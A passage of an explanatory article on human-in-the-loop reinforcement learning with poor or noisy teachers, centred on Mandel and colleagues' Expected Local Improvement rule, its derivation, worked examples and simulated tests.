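# Human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning when the human teacher is poor or noisy

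## How a learning system uses a human teacher

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever raised the score. In human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning, a person, called the teacher, takes part while the program, called the learner, is training. The teacher might propose actions, take over the controls, or judge the results.

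The teacher may not need to be able to do the task reasonably well, although researchers commonly assume that they can. A learner with its own measure of success can try the teacher's suggestions, drop the ones that fail and keep the occasional good one. In *Where to Add Actions in Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Mandel, Liu and colleagues, 2017), the learner improved even when simulated teachers proposed mostly bad actions. Whether this carries over to other kinds of teaching depends on what the teacher supplies and on whether anything besides the teacher's opinion measures success.

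### States, actions and rewards

In an educational game, a reinforcement learning program might choose which hint to show a stuck pupil. The state is whatever the program can observe at that moment: the puzzle, the number of failed attempts, and the hints already on screen. Showing a particular hint is an action. The reward is a number the program receives afterwards, for example 1 if the pupil solves the puzzle and 0 if not. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and learning means changing the policy to collect more total reward. Mandel's *Better Education Through Improved Reinforcement Learning* uses the same framework for deciding what to tell a frustrated helpline caller or which tests to run on a patient.

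The words "in total" matter. As *Reinforcement Learning for Education* (2021) points out, an action affects the next state as well as the immediate reward. A hint that gives the answer away gets the pupil through this puzzle and may leave them helpless on the next one. The learner therefore estimates values. The value of a state, written V(s), is the total future reward it expects from that state; the value of an action in a state, written Q(s, a), is the total it expects after taking that action there. One standard rule for improving the estimates, which da Silva, Glatt and Costa (2017), in *Simultaneously Learning and Advising in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, set out, is

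Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, α sets how far each experience moves the estimate, and γ, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. Suppose a give-away hint and a gentle nudge both get the pupil through the current puzzle, so r = 1 for each, but the next hint has a Q of 0.2 after the give-away and 2 after the nudge. With γ = 0.9, the two estimates move towards 1.18 and 2.8. The nudge ends up with the higher value even though both hints led to the same immediate reward.

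Early estimates are often wrong, and a learner that always took the action with the highest Q might never discover the error, for example when a good hint happens to fail with its first pupil. So the learner also explores. *Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013) describes a common scheme in which the learner takes the action with the highest Q most of the time and a random action with some small probability.

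### Why random search is not enough

Random exploration works when a learning system chooses from a dozen hints, but fails when it has to compose the hint itself. A vocabulary of a thousand words gives 10³⁰ strings of ten words, nearly all of them nonsense, and each trial uses up a real pupil's time. Mandel and colleagues make this point about text, sound and images. They note that designers usually get around the problem by writing a small set of actions by hand for the system to choose from, but then even a perfect policy can be no better than the set allows.

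Robots have a similar problem with movement. The humanoid robot in *ROVE* (2026) has a 50-dimensional action space for its body joints and dexterous hands. Rewards are also scarce. In the robot experiments in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the learner receives 10 points for completing the task and loses 0.05 at every other step. A robot that moves its arm at random may go a very long time without earning the 10 points, and until it does, it has almost nothing to learn from.

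A teacher narrows the learner's search. Torrey and Taylor describe advice as a particularly lucky form of exploration, which is a useful description because the learner can check advice as it would any other guess.

### Four roles for a teacher

Correcting a teacher's errors is simplest when the teacher adds a new action. The tutor writes a new hint, the program shows it to some pupils, and the ordinary update rule assigns it a value using the task reward, a score for success that does not depend on the teacher's opinion. A useless hint wastes some trials and some pupils' time before the learner stops choosing it. Advice about existing actions can work the same way. In *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (Amir, Kamar and colleagues, 2016), the learner carries out the suggested action and then updates its Q-values as it would after any other action.

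Overriding, or intervention, is a more forceful method in which the teacher takes control and the teacher's action replaces the learner's. For example, a tutor watching a tutoring program might cancel its hint and type a different one, or a robot operator might take the controls when the gripper drifts off course. These settings often have a task reward, but some algorithms make little use of it and copy the teacher's actions instead. An override also prevents the learner from observing how its own action would have turned out.

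That second difficulty is worst when the teacher only blocks actions. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) considers a learner on a grid with lava pits, whose teacher cancels any move into the lava and sends back a large penalty instead. If the teacher wrongly blocks a good move, the learner never gets the task reward that would show the mistake. The paper works out how cautious an imperfect teacher has to be. If the teacher knows that its estimates of Q are never off by more than β, it should block only actions whose estimates are more than 2β below the best estimate. This rule never blocks the best action, because that action's estimate is at most β too low and any other action's is at most β too high. Any action left unblocked is at most 4β worse than the best.

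A teacher can also signal that something is going wrong without showing what to do instead. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) give the learner a reward of −1 for the step that led to an intervention and 0 for every other step, so the learner tries to avoid interventions. They argue that detecting a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. However, the learner receives no task reward. If a tutor objects to good hints, the program will learn to avoid them, and pupils' results can't correct this because they aren't part of the reward.

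The remaining role is judging results, where the teacher's rating is itself the reward. The program learns to show hints that the tutor rates highly, whether or not they help pupils solve more puzzles, and a mistaken rating becomes part of the goal. People may also be less effective in this role. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports a trial in which people who suggested actions outperformed people who evaluated actions.

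### Ways of teaching badly

"A bad teacher" can mean several things, and they do different damage.

A poor teacher is one whose typical suggestion is bad, such as a tutor who writes ten hints of which nine are useless. If the learner can test each hint against a task reward and keep the best, the average quality of the hints matters much less than whether any of them is good.

A noisy teacher, such as a tutor who knows the material but is careless, makes unpredictable errors that can be reduced by averaging repeated ratings. If each rating has a random error of typical size σ and a constant error b, the average of n independent ratings has a typical error of √(b² + σ²/n). With σ = 2 points on a ten-point scale and no constant error, averaging 25 ratings reduces the typical error to 0.4 points. Averaging does not reduce systematic error, which the teacher repeats in the same situation. A tutor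 who rates every give-away hint three points too high will still be three points too high after ten thousand ratings. Da Silva and colleagues describe majority voting among several teachers as more robust against bad advice, but it does not correct a misconception the teachers share.

Inconsistency between demonstrations can reveal noisy teaching but not systematic errors, because a person who makes the same mistake every time looks consistent. Zhao and colleagues fitted a statistical distribution to 20 human demonstrations of hanging up a Chinese knot. They found that people acted consistently when picking the knot up and inconsistently where the task demanded precision, which is good evidence of where the noise lies.

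*Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019) warns that consecutive errors by a trainer can lengthen training, and the 2020 study of human advisers says that even a small amount of incorrect advice may be quite harmful. The harm presumably depends on how readily the learner can abandon the advice.

Even a skilled teacher can intervene at the wrong time. Luo and colleagues imagine a safety driver in a self-driving car who slams on the brakes just before a collision. Braking may be right at that instant, but a learner that copies it learns to brake hard at the last moment instead of learning to avoid the situation. People do seem to step in late. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) found that people supervising a simulated robot tended to take over after its progress had stalled, rather than in response to a single bad action.

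### Learning by copying

Imitation learning does not use a task reward. The learner collects pairs of states and the teacher's actions, and adjusts its policy until it tends to do what the teacher did. The basic form, behavioural cloning, typically minimises the sum of −log π(a|s) over these pairs, where π(a|s) is the probability the policy assigns to the teacher's action a in state s.

Small copying errors then compound. Suppose the clone makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, and that one mistake puts it in a situation the teacher never demonstrated, where it keeps making mistakes. Over H steps, the expected number of bad steps grows roughly as εH²/2. With one mistake per thousand steps and a task of 100 steps, that is about 5 bad steps, compared with 0.1 if the clone could recover at once. In DAgger, a method from 2011, the learner acts, the teacher labels the states it reached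 with the right actions, and the learner is retrained on the enlarged set of examples. The error then grows in proportion to H instead of H². Labelling actions after the fact is awkward for driving or robotics, so in a variant called HG-DAgger the teacher takes over the controls and the learner copies what the teacher does.

DAgger fixes compounding errors but still assumes that the teacher is right. The training loss is lowest when the learner does exactly what the teacher does, so a hint better than the tutor's counts as an error. Luo and colleagues conclude that such methods cannot improve on the expert. However, if a tutor picks the best hint seven times in ten and picks at random otherwise, an imitator that always gives the tutor's most frequent hint will do better than the tutor. This removes only the tutor's random mistakes, not habitual ones. *OHP-RL* (2026) notes more generally that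 the quality and coverage of the intervention data limit what an interactive imitator can achieve.

Copying a human's interventions can make a policy worse. In the experiments of *ROVE* on two humanoid tasks (erasing a whiteboard and putting bread into a toaster), HG-DAgger ended up worse than the policy it had started from, and the robot often moved hesitantly. This is probably because even skilled operators hesitate or pull the hand back when they first take control of a humanoid, and HG-DAgger learned to do the same. Two tasks on one robot are too few to show that copying interventions usually backfires.

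### The assumption that the teacher is competent

Researchers differ in how competent they assume the teacher to be. *Agents Teaching Agents*, a survey by Da Silva, Warnell and colleagues (2020), assumes only that "teachers are competent in the learner's task", though not necessarily better than the learner at all times. Luo and colleagues say that interactive imitation methods generally assume near-optimal interventions. Zhao and colleagues write that earlier methods for real robots often assume interventions are "optimal across the entire state space", and *ROVE* says much the same.

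These descriptions call for some caution because they come from people introducing methods that tolerate worse teachers. *ROVE* counts HIL-SERL, a leading method for training robots with human corrections, among those that assume optimal corrections, but Zhao and colleagues grant that HIL-SERL's objective of maximising task reward is compatible with suboptimal ones. The assumption that teachers are optimal is easy to reject, since hardly anyone acts optimally all the time. The milder assumption that the teacher must be able to do the task reasonably well is more worth testing. It may not always hold either, because performing and teaching are different skills. *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* suggests that a weaker performer may sometimes be the better trainer, having spent more time in the unusual situations where a learner needs help.

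Clouse's doctoral work, *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning* (1996), is an early example of the mild assumption. Clouse wanted the learner to decide when to ask an imperfect trainer for advice. According to Amir and colleagues, the learner asks when the difference between its highest and lowest Q-values in the current state is below a threshold. The hint program would ask its tutor when all the hints looked about equally good. Mandel and colleagues describe the expert in this setting as someone who, "though not perfect, can perform the task fairly well". Da Silva, Glatt and Costa likewise describe Clouse's trainer as automated and moderately expert, and report that Clouse concluded too much advice could hamper the learner.

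The rule is ambiguous because similar Q-values may mean either that the learner has not yet learned which hint is best or that the choice makes no difference, in which case the question is wasted. Torrey and Taylor computed the same difference from a fully trained teacher's Q-values and took a small gap as a sign that the state is unimportant. When Amir and colleagues tried Clouse's rule in the game Pac-Man, the learner improved faster than it did without advice. The rule did less well than having the teacher watch constantly and correct mistakes in important states. That approach averaged about 3,056 points after 200 games, against 2,688 for the next best method. But the teacher in these experiments was a program trained until its performance stopped improving, so the comparison concerns when to ask a competent teacher, in a game with at most four possible moves, all of which the learner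 could have tried for itself.

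## Choosing where to ask a person for a new action

Clouse's rule of asking where the learner is unsure makes little sense when the teacher must invent new actions. If the hints for a puzzle all look equally good because the learner has hardly tried them, another hint only gives it more to test. Mandel and colleagues therefore needed a different rule for choosing where to ask.

### The framework

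The learner starts with at least one action in each state, such as one default hint for each situation in a game. It gathers experience in episodes of limited length. When the teacher decides to write a new action, which happens from time to time, the learner picks the state where the teacher will add it.

The learner is given a list of states, a list of possible outcomes, and the reward and next state that each outcome brings. In a maze, the outcomes might be moving one square in each direction or hitting a wall. The learner does not have the probability of each outcome after each action, or a model of how the teacher comes up with actions.

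One algorithm chooses among the existing actions during an episode, and a separate rule chooses the state at which to ask for a new one. The teacher decides when to add an action. Mandel notes in the thesis that a teacher who adds actions too fast gives the learner more than it can test, while one who adds them too slowly leaves good actions undiscovered. *Online Decision Making with Generative Action Sets* (2025) addresses this timing problem by letting the learner either reuse an action or create another at a one-time cost. But it assumes that each new action suits its situation perfectly, so it doesn't cover poor teachers.

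Mandel and colleagues use posterior sampling to choose among existing actions. *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (Osband, Van Roy and Russo, 2013) describes the method. The learner keeps a probability distribution over the ways its environment might work. Before each episode, it draws one possible environment from this distribution, computes the best policy for it, and follows that policy until the episode ends. It then updates the distribution based on what happened.

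An untested hint might be good or bad, so it comes out best in some of the draws and the learner tries it. After several failures it rarely comes out best, and the learner almost stops using it without anyone having to label it as bad.

Osband and colleagues prove that the expected reward lost through learning, compared with acting optimally from the start, is at most of order τS√(AT log(SAT)), where τ is the length of an episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions per state and T the total number of steps. Ignoring the logarithm, quadrupling the number of actions doubles the bound, which gives a rough idea of how much useless suggestions might add to the loss. However, the theorem assumes a fixed set of actions and averages over environments drawn from the learner's prior. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that learning may still be slow in particular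 hard environments.

This form of posterior sampling needs a manageable list of states. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) adapts it to tasks in ordinary language, using separate language models to update the distribution, sample from it and choose actions. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) reports that this version still explored efficiently, including in the word game Wordle.

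### What makes a state worth asking about

A state that already has an excellent hint has little to gain from another, so the best place to ask is not always where the teacher's suggestions have worked best so far. The spread of the suggestions also matters. If hints for two puzzles have the same average value but vary much more for one of them, Mandel and colleagues would rather ask about the puzzle with more variation, since a new hint there is more likely to be exceptional.

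Asking wherever a new action would most improve overall performance can miss improvements that depend on each other. Suppose few pupils reach the second stage of a puzzle, and the learner has only useless hints for that stage. A better hint for the first stage would improve performance little, because pupils would then get stuck at the second. A better hint for the second stage would also add little, because few pupils get that far. Choosing only by the largest immediate gain could therefore neglect both stages.

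Mandel and colleagues propose Expected Local Improvement (ELI), a rule based on how much a new action would raise the value of the state where it is added. In a tutoring program, for example, a good second-stage hint raises the value of the second stage even if few pupils reach it. Once that value is high, a better first-stage hint becomes worth adding too. Improvements therefore tend to start near the rewards and move back to earlier states.

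### From an integral to a simple score

Let A now stand for the set of actions already available in state s, and n for their number. Let p(x) be the probability density with which the teacher suggests a new action x. Write V(s | A) for the value of the state when the learner makes the best use of A, and V(s | A, x) for its value once x is available too. The expected local improvement is the average gain over everything the teacher might suggest:

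ELI(s) = ∫ [V(s | A, x) − V(s | A)] p(x) dx

The bracket is never negative, because a learner that knows x is useless can ignore it. Useless suggestions contribute zero, so the integral only needs to cover suggestions that raise the value. The calculation leaves out the trials the learner spends discovering that a suggestion is bad.

The learner cannot compute the integral, since it knows neither p(x) nor the value of an action that nobody has invented yet. ELI replaces V(s | A, x) with Vmax(s), the highest value that any new action could give the state. In a maze, this would be the value of an action that always moved to the best neighbouring square. The replacement can only make the result larger. And because Vmax(s) does not depend on x, it comes out of the integral:

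ELI(s) ≤ [Vmax(s) − V(s | A)] × P(the new action improves on A)

The score is now a gap multiplied by a chance, and the learner has to estimate both.

### Two kinds of optimism

Using Vmax(s) is optimistic because it treats any improvement from the next suggestion as the largest possible. Reinforcement learning algorithms often use such optimism to ensure that they explore what is still uncertain. An underestimate could make the learner ignore a state permanently, whereas an overestimate leads it to request an action there and learn from the result.

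ELI is also optimistic about the actions it already has, replacing V(s | A) with a deliberately high estimate, V̂(s). This narrows the gap and makes ELI less likely to ask about that state, whereas optimism about new actions makes it more likely to ask. Mandel and colleagues explain that the two kinds of uncertainty are reduced in different ways. The learner has to ask the teacher to find out what new hints the teacher might come up with, but it has to try its existing hints on pupils to find out how good they are, and a new hint would not help with that.

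Adding a hint therefore tends to lower the score of its state immediately. The learner has not yet tried the hint, which might be excellent, so V̂(s) rises and the learner asks elsewhere. If the hint then proves bad in trials, V̂(s) falls and the state becomes a candidate again. States that the learner can hardly ever reach also score low, because it knows so little about their actions that V̂(s) stays high.

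The standard version of ELI takes its optimistic estimate from BOSS ("best of sampled set"), which Asmuth, Li and colleagues introduced in *A Bayesian Sampling Approach to Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2012). For each action, ELI draws ten plausible sets of outcome probabilities and keeps the set that gives the highest value. In a small test environment, Asmuth and colleagues found that rewards generally rose with the number of draws, and that ten draws did significantly better than one.

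### Why the chance of improvement ignores the teacher's quality

Suppose the values of a teacher's suggestions are independent draws from one continuous distribution. After n suggestions, the next one is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1, so it is the best so far with probability 1/(n + 1). Godrèche, Majumdar and Schehr (2017) derive the same rule for records in a series of numbers in *Record statistics of a strongly correlated time series*, and stress that it does not depend on the distribution.

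It therefore holds however bad the teacher is. If one tutor's hints raise pupils' success rate by 0 to 1 percentage point and another's raise it by 0 to 30, each tutor's sixth hint still has a one in six chance of beating all of the first five. The better tutor's hints produce much larger improvements, but not more often.

The formula assumes that suggestions are independent. A teacher who keeps rewording one idea or offers the best idea first will set fewer records than it predicts, and one who learns from experience will set more. Ties also change the probability of a record. If only two actions are possible and the teacher picks each with equal probability, the next suggestion improves on n earlier ones only if all of those were the worse action and the new one is the better. The probability of this is 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, or one in 64 after five suggestions.

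Mandel and colleagues use Bayesian inference to derive almost the same formula. Let θ be the unknown probability that the next action beats the current best. They start with a Beta(1, 1) distribution for θ, which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely and has the same effect as one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. None of the n existing actions beats the current best, so they count as n further failures. The updated distribution is Beta(1, n + 1), whose mean is 1/(n + 2). The formula doesn't include the existing actions' values because each new best action raises the value that the next action must beat.

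The final score is

score(s) = [Vmax(s) − V̂(s)] / (n + 2)

A state's value can depend on how many steps remain in the episode, so the learner computes this score for every step and adds the results. It then asks for a new action at the state with the highest total.

### A worked example

This example uses a single step to keep the arithmetic simple. State A has a Vmax of 10, an estimated value of 8 and one action, so its score is (10 − 8)/3, or about 0.67. State B has the same Vmax, an estimated value of 4 and five actions, so its score is (10 − 4)/7, or about 0.86. The learner asks at B because the larger gap outweighs the poor results of earlier suggestions there.

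Suppose the new action at B is useless, and B's estimated value is still 4 after testing. B now has six actions, so its score falls to 6/8, or 0.75, and the learner asks there again. If that suggestion also fails, B's score falls to 6/9, which ties with A at 0.67. One more failure would lower B's score to 0.6, and the learner would turn to A. If the first new action had instead raised B's value to 9, the score would have dropped to 1/8 and the learner would have moved on immediately.

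The choice between A and B was close. With the exact record probability of 1/(n + 1), both states would have scored 1 at the start. The prior changes n + 1 to n + 2, which favours the state with more actions.

The example also shows how ELI behaves when the teacher never improves anything. The learner keeps the two scores roughly level, and since B's gap is three times as large as A's, n + 2 becomes about three times as large at B as at A. In the long run, about three quarters of the requests go to B. ELI shifts requests away from a hopeless state only gradually, because the size of past improvements there affects the score only through the gap that remains.

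A gap can also persist because the learner treats different situations as the same. If it can't distinguish frustrated pupils from confident ones, there may be no single hint that suits both. *Value Driven Representation for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Keramati and Brunskill, 2019) presents a method in which the learner asks a human designer for a way to tell situations apart. For each observation, the learner uses past data to estimate how much the best policy would change and gain if that observation were split in two, then proposes the most promising split. In a test with a simulated maze and simulated designers, the method found the best policy by splitting one ambiguous observation.

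### A guarantee against neglecting states

Dividing by n + 2 keeps ELI from asking at the same state forever. It is harder to show that ELI never abandons a state where suggestions could still help. If a teacher quickly adds many untested actions to the states that follow s, the optimistic estimates for those states could rise towards their maximum. V̂(s) depends on these estimates, so it could also rise and close the gap at s.

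Mandel and colleagues prove a "non-starving" lemma that rules this out under four assumptions:

- The learner's prior over the outcomes of each action is an independent Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities, with the same positive weight on every outcome.
- For a chosen margin ε, there is some number of actions per state after which further additions raise a state's value by at most ε.
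- The true environment is a draw from the learner's prior, possibly restricted to a class of environments to which the prior gives non-zero probability.
- Every state has two outcomes that lead to the same next state but pay different rewards.

Then, as the number of requests goes to infinity, ELI collects enough actions that the best policy using them comes within ε of the best policy possible with the full set of actions.

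The proof is by contradiction. Suppose ELI eventually stops asking at a state where more suggestions would help. It must then ask infinitely often at another state, whose score shrinks towards zero as n grows. ELI can keep choosing that state only if the first state's score also goes to zero. Since n stays small at the first state, this requires V̂ to approach Vmax. The estimated probability of the lower-value outcome would then have to go to zero, because otherwise shifting probability to the higher-value outcome would raise the value. Under the Dirichlet prior, the true probability of each outcome is above zero with probability one, so the gap between V̂ and Vmax does not close.

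The lemma does not require suggestions to be independent draws or to be good. Its second assumption concerns how soon suggestions stop helping, so a teacher with nothing useful to offer satisfies it immediately. The lemma also doesn't specify how long the process takes. Mandel and colleagues call the property fairly weak, since any rule could obtain it by occasionally asking at a random state. One of their own test environments, a maze with five outcomes, seems to violate the fourth assumption because each outcome leads to a different square.

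### Tests with random suggestions

Mandel and colleagues tested ELI in three simulated environments with simulated teachers. Each state began with one action, and every 20 episodes the teacher added another at the state the learner chose. The teacher picked uniformly at random from all possible actions and could pick the same one twice. They compared ELI with two simple baselines. "Random" chose any state the learner had visited with equal probability, and "Frequency" favoured states in proportion to how often the learner had visited them. All the curves are averages over 1,000 runs.

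| Environment | States | Possible actions per state | Outcomes | Maximum steps per episode | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riverswim | 6 | 2 | 5 | 20 | 500 |
| Marblemaze | 36 | 4 | 5 or 96 | 30 | 2,000 |
| Large Action Task | 13 | 1,048,576 | 273 | 5 | 500 |

Riverswim is a chain of six states with a small reward at the left end and a much larger one at the right. Swimming left always works but swimming right often fails, so the learner has to persist to reach the larger reward. ELI beat both baselines, and Frequency did worse than Random. If the third state has no action for swimming right, for example, the learner stays in that state or those to its left. Frequency, which favors the states the learner visits most, then makes many of its requests where no improvement is possible.

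In Marblemaze, the learner must reach a goal on a six-by-six grid while avoiding pits, and its moves sometimes slip sideways. ELI had an extremely large advantage over Random here. The learner had the locations of the goal and pits in advance, and could infer which squares were likely to lie on a good route. When Mandel and colleagues replaced the five informative outcomes with 96 combinations of reward and next square, ELI still did well, but its lead over Random shrank, so part of the original advantage came from this information.

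The Large Action Task has more than a million possible actions in each state, and gives a higher reward the closer an action is to the best one for that state. A run of 500 episodes allows only about 25 requests, or two per state, so almost every state could still benefit from a better action. Frequency beat Random because a frequently visited state was usually worth improving. ELI clearly beat Random and did as well as or better than the other variants.

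ELI-Limit, a cruder variant of ELI, sets the chance of improvement to 1 and caps the number of actions per state, raising the cap once every visited state has reached it. It did worse than ELI in Riverswim and much worse in Marblemaze. ELI-Limit spreads requests evenly up to the cap, whereas ELI can return several times to a state with a large gap.

The remaining variants differ in how they compute the optimistic estimate V̂. Two of them, ELI-UCRL and ELI-MBIE, use the most favourable outcome probabilities within some distance of the observed frequencies. This allowed distance shrinks as the learner tries the action more often. On the measure they use, two distributions can be at most 2 apart. While the allowed distance is at least 2, the estimate can put all the probability on the best outcome, so V̂ equals Vmax and the score is zero.

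For ELI-MBIE, the distance after N trials with O possible outcomes is √(2 ln((2ᴼ − 2)/0.05)/N). With five outcomes, the distance falls below 2 after four trials, and ELI-MBIE slightly outperformed standard ELI in Riverswim. With 273 outcomes, it takes 97 trials to fall below 2. The learner in the Large Action Task takes at most 100 steps between requests, spread over 13 states, so ELI-MBIE would have had little basis for telling states apart for much of a run. It performed poorly in that task and in the 96-outcome maze.

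ELI-UCRL uses a wider margin and was the only variant that failed to beat the baselines in Riverswim. With two actions per state, its formula requires about 46 trials of an action by the hundredth episode before the margin has any effect. ELI-Thompson, by contrast, was not optimistic enough to match standard ELI in the 96-outcome maze. It relied on a single random draw, redrawn if it fell below the average.

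These tests measure how well ELI chooses states, not what a person contributes, because a random number generator could replace a teacher who suggests actions uniformly at random. The baselines are also easy to beat, since a game designer would normally look for places where pupils get stuck and write hints for those places.

How much the choice of moment or place matters also depends on the task. In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muraleedharan and J H (2025) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a cube, and the arm asked for the correct action when its progress stalled. It learned to succeed every time, compared with 61% of the time without help. Asking at random moments worked just as well with about as many requests, which Muraleedharan and J H attribute to the simplicity of the task.

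### A teacher who improves

Real teachers may get better with practice, which would violate the assumption behind ELI's estimate of the chance of improvement. Mandel and colleagues simulated such a teacher in the Large Action Task. Until a state had an ideal action, each new action had a one-in-two chance of a higher immediate reward than the best action added there so far, and otherwise matched it. ELI's formula put the chance of improvement at one in six after four actions and one in twelve after ten.

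ELI still outperformed Random and Frequency. ELI-Limit, which does not assume that the chance declines, did no better than ELI. One likely reason is that ELI only has to rank the states correctly. When this teacher improved on an action, the new action was on average less than half as far from the ideal as the old one, so the largest gains were in states with the most room for improvement. The gap in ELI's score points to those states. The simulated teacher was also unusually dependable, since it never proposed an action with a lower immediate reward than the best one already available in that state.

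## A simulated teacher whose suggestions are mostly bad

Mandel and colleagues also tested a simulated teacher in the Large Action Task that was more likely to suggest actions that earned less reward. They did this to check the assumption that a teacher must be able to do the task reasonably well. The learner did much better with this teacher's suggestions than without them. How well this result generalizes depends on details of the task and the teacher, most of which are in an appendix to Mandel's thesis.

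### The task in detail

An action in the Large Action Task is a string of 20 bits, so there are more than a million possible actions. At the start of a run, the program draws 13 random strings as the states and, for each state, another random string as its best action. The reward for an action is the number of bits that match the state's best action, minus 10, so it ranges from −10 to 10 and averages 0 for actions chosen uniformly at random.

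The action also determines the next state. The program compares the action with the current state's string, writes a 1 wherever the two differ and a 0 wherever they agree, and moves the learner to the state whose string is closest to the result. With 13 possible next states and 21 rewards, there are 273 outcomes. An action with a mediocre reward can be worth taking if it leads to a better state.

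*Reinforcement Learning with Factored States and Actions* (Sallans and Hinton, 2004) used an earlier version of the task to test a method for finding good actions in very large action spaces. The next state did not depend on the action in that version. Mandel added this dependence so that the learner would have to plan ahead.

The learner in Mandel's version cannot see the bits. It treats each action as a separate item with unknown results, so it cannot use what it learns about one action to judge another that differs by one bit. If it could see the bits and compose its own actions, it would hardly need a teacher, because it could start with any string, flip the bits one at a time and keep each flip that raised the reward. That would find a state's highest-reward action in 21 trials. Hiding the bits makes the task more like writing hints, where no such procedure exists.

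### How bad the teacher is

As in the earlier tests, each state starts with one random action, and the teacher makes about 25 suggestions in a run. The teacher suggests each action with probability proportional to the number of bits that differ from the state's best action. It is therefore 20 times as likely to suggest the action with all 20 bits wrong as a particular action with one bit wrong, and it never suggests the best action.

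This teacher is less bad than it sounds, because most strings have about half their bits right. There are C(20, d) strings at distance d, so the probability that a suggestion lies at distance d is proportional to

d × C(20, d) = 20 × C(19, d − 1)

The teacher is therefore equivalent to someone who picks one bit at random, sets it wrong, and guesses the other 19 by coin toss, so the distance is 1 plus the number of wrong guesses. The average distance is 10.5 and the average reward is −0.5. Half the suggestions earn less than 0, about 32% earn more than 0, and 8.4% earn 3 or more. These figures follow from the definition of the teacher and appear in neither the paper nor the thesis.

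The thesis could also be read as describing a harsher teacher, who first picks a distance with probability proportional to its size and then picks an action at that distance. That teacher's suggestions would average −3.7. The paper's statement that an action's probability falls linearly as its reward rises fits the milder teacher better.

### The four curves

Mandel and colleagues plotted total reward over the 500 episodes for four combinations of learner and suggestions.

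In the first combination, the teacher added no actions. The learner had only one random action in each state, so it had no choices to make and its expected reward was 0. In the second, called ELI-NoLearn, a policy chose uniformly at random among the available actions, while ELI used data from a separate learner to choose the states where the teacher added actions. This policy got worse as the teacher added actions. The other two combinations used a learner that tested the suggestions by posterior sampling. The teacher added actions at randomly chosen states in one and at states ELI picked in the other. Both learners improved greatly, and the one with ELI did best.

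The comparison between ELI-NoLearn and the learner with ELI is the most informative, because both receive the same suggestions and differ only in how they choose among them. Suppose a state's starting action earns 0 and the teacher adds five more, which earn −4, −2, −1, 0 and 3. A policy that picks among the six at random averages about −0.7, so the teacher has made it worse. A learner that has tried all six can always choose the action that earns 3.

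The random policy's decline is easier to explain if the program used the harsher teacher. With the milder one, the decline is a little surprising, because ELI tends to query the teacher where the existing actions are poor, and adding a suggestion that earns −0.5 on average alongside an action that earns −2 would raise the average there.

Mandel and colleagues call the learner's performance excellent, which is true compared with having no suggestions. Their plot goes up to 4,000 points, while taking the highest-reward action at all 2,500 steps would have scored 25,000. Even the best learner therefore averaged at most 1.6 points per step out of a possible 10, though it could hardly have done much better with only about two suggestions per state.

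### The best suggestion and the average one

A learner that can drop bad suggestions benefits from the best one it has received so far. The table gives the expected reward of the best of n suggestions for one state, calculated from the definitions above. The calculation does not account for the state each action leads to.

| Suggestions (n) | Uniformly random | Poor teacher | Harsher teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
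| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −3.7 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.7 | −0.9 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| 20 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| 40 | 4.7 | 4.1 | 7.1 |

The average quality of the poor teacher's suggestions never changes, but two suggestions are enough to bring the expected best above 0.

The harsher teacher's average suggestion is 3.7 points worse than a random one, but the teacher is clearly the better source for a learner with time to test ten or more suggestions. Its suggestions vary much more, so more of them are very good. About 7.1% earn 5 or more, compared with 2.1% of random suggestions.

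### Would random suggestions have done as well?

Mandel and colleagues did not plot the poor teacher against uniformly random suggestions, which would probably have done better. A random suggestion has a 13.2% chance of earning 3 or more, compared with 8.4% for one from the poor teacher. The best of five random suggestions averages about 2.6, compared with about 2.0 for the best of five from the poor teacher, which needs roughly twice as many suggestions to reach the same level. The harsher teacher would also have done worse than random suggestions in a run this short, because it needs more than five suggestions per state to catch up.

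The experiment is therefore good evidence that a learner can benefit from a source whose suggestions are usually bad, but it isn't evidence that a bad human teacher contributes anything a random number generator could not. To contribute more, the teacher's rare best suggestions would have to be better than the best the machine can produce on its own in the same number of trials.

When hints are text, even a bad tutor's hints are much better than random strings. If nine in ten of the tutor's hints are useless, the chance that at least one of five is useful is still 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, while five random strings of words will almost certainly all be nonsense. The tutor is a poor teacher only in a limited sense, because they can write intelligible sentences and see roughly what the puzzle is about, which rules out nearly all the useless strings before the learner tests anything.

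Random strings are also a weak baseline now that language models can write text. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) had a small language model answer 512 school mathematics questions 32 times each. Only 20.9% of the answers were correct, but 77.2% of the questions received at least one correct answer, which a perfect checker could pick out. The model was a poor teacher that occasionally made good suggestions, and a human teacher would have to do better.

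If every answer had had an independent 20.9% chance of being correct, 32 attempts would have included a correct one 99.9% of the time. The actual figure is much lower because some questions were far harder for the model than others, and it kept failing on those. This suggests that a person who is no better than the model on average, but who fails on different questions, could supply correct answers that the model would rarely produce even with more attempts.

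### What it costs to reject a bad suggestion

The learner has to try a suggestion to find out that it is bad. This took few tries in the Large Action Task because the same action in the same state always gives the same reward and next state.

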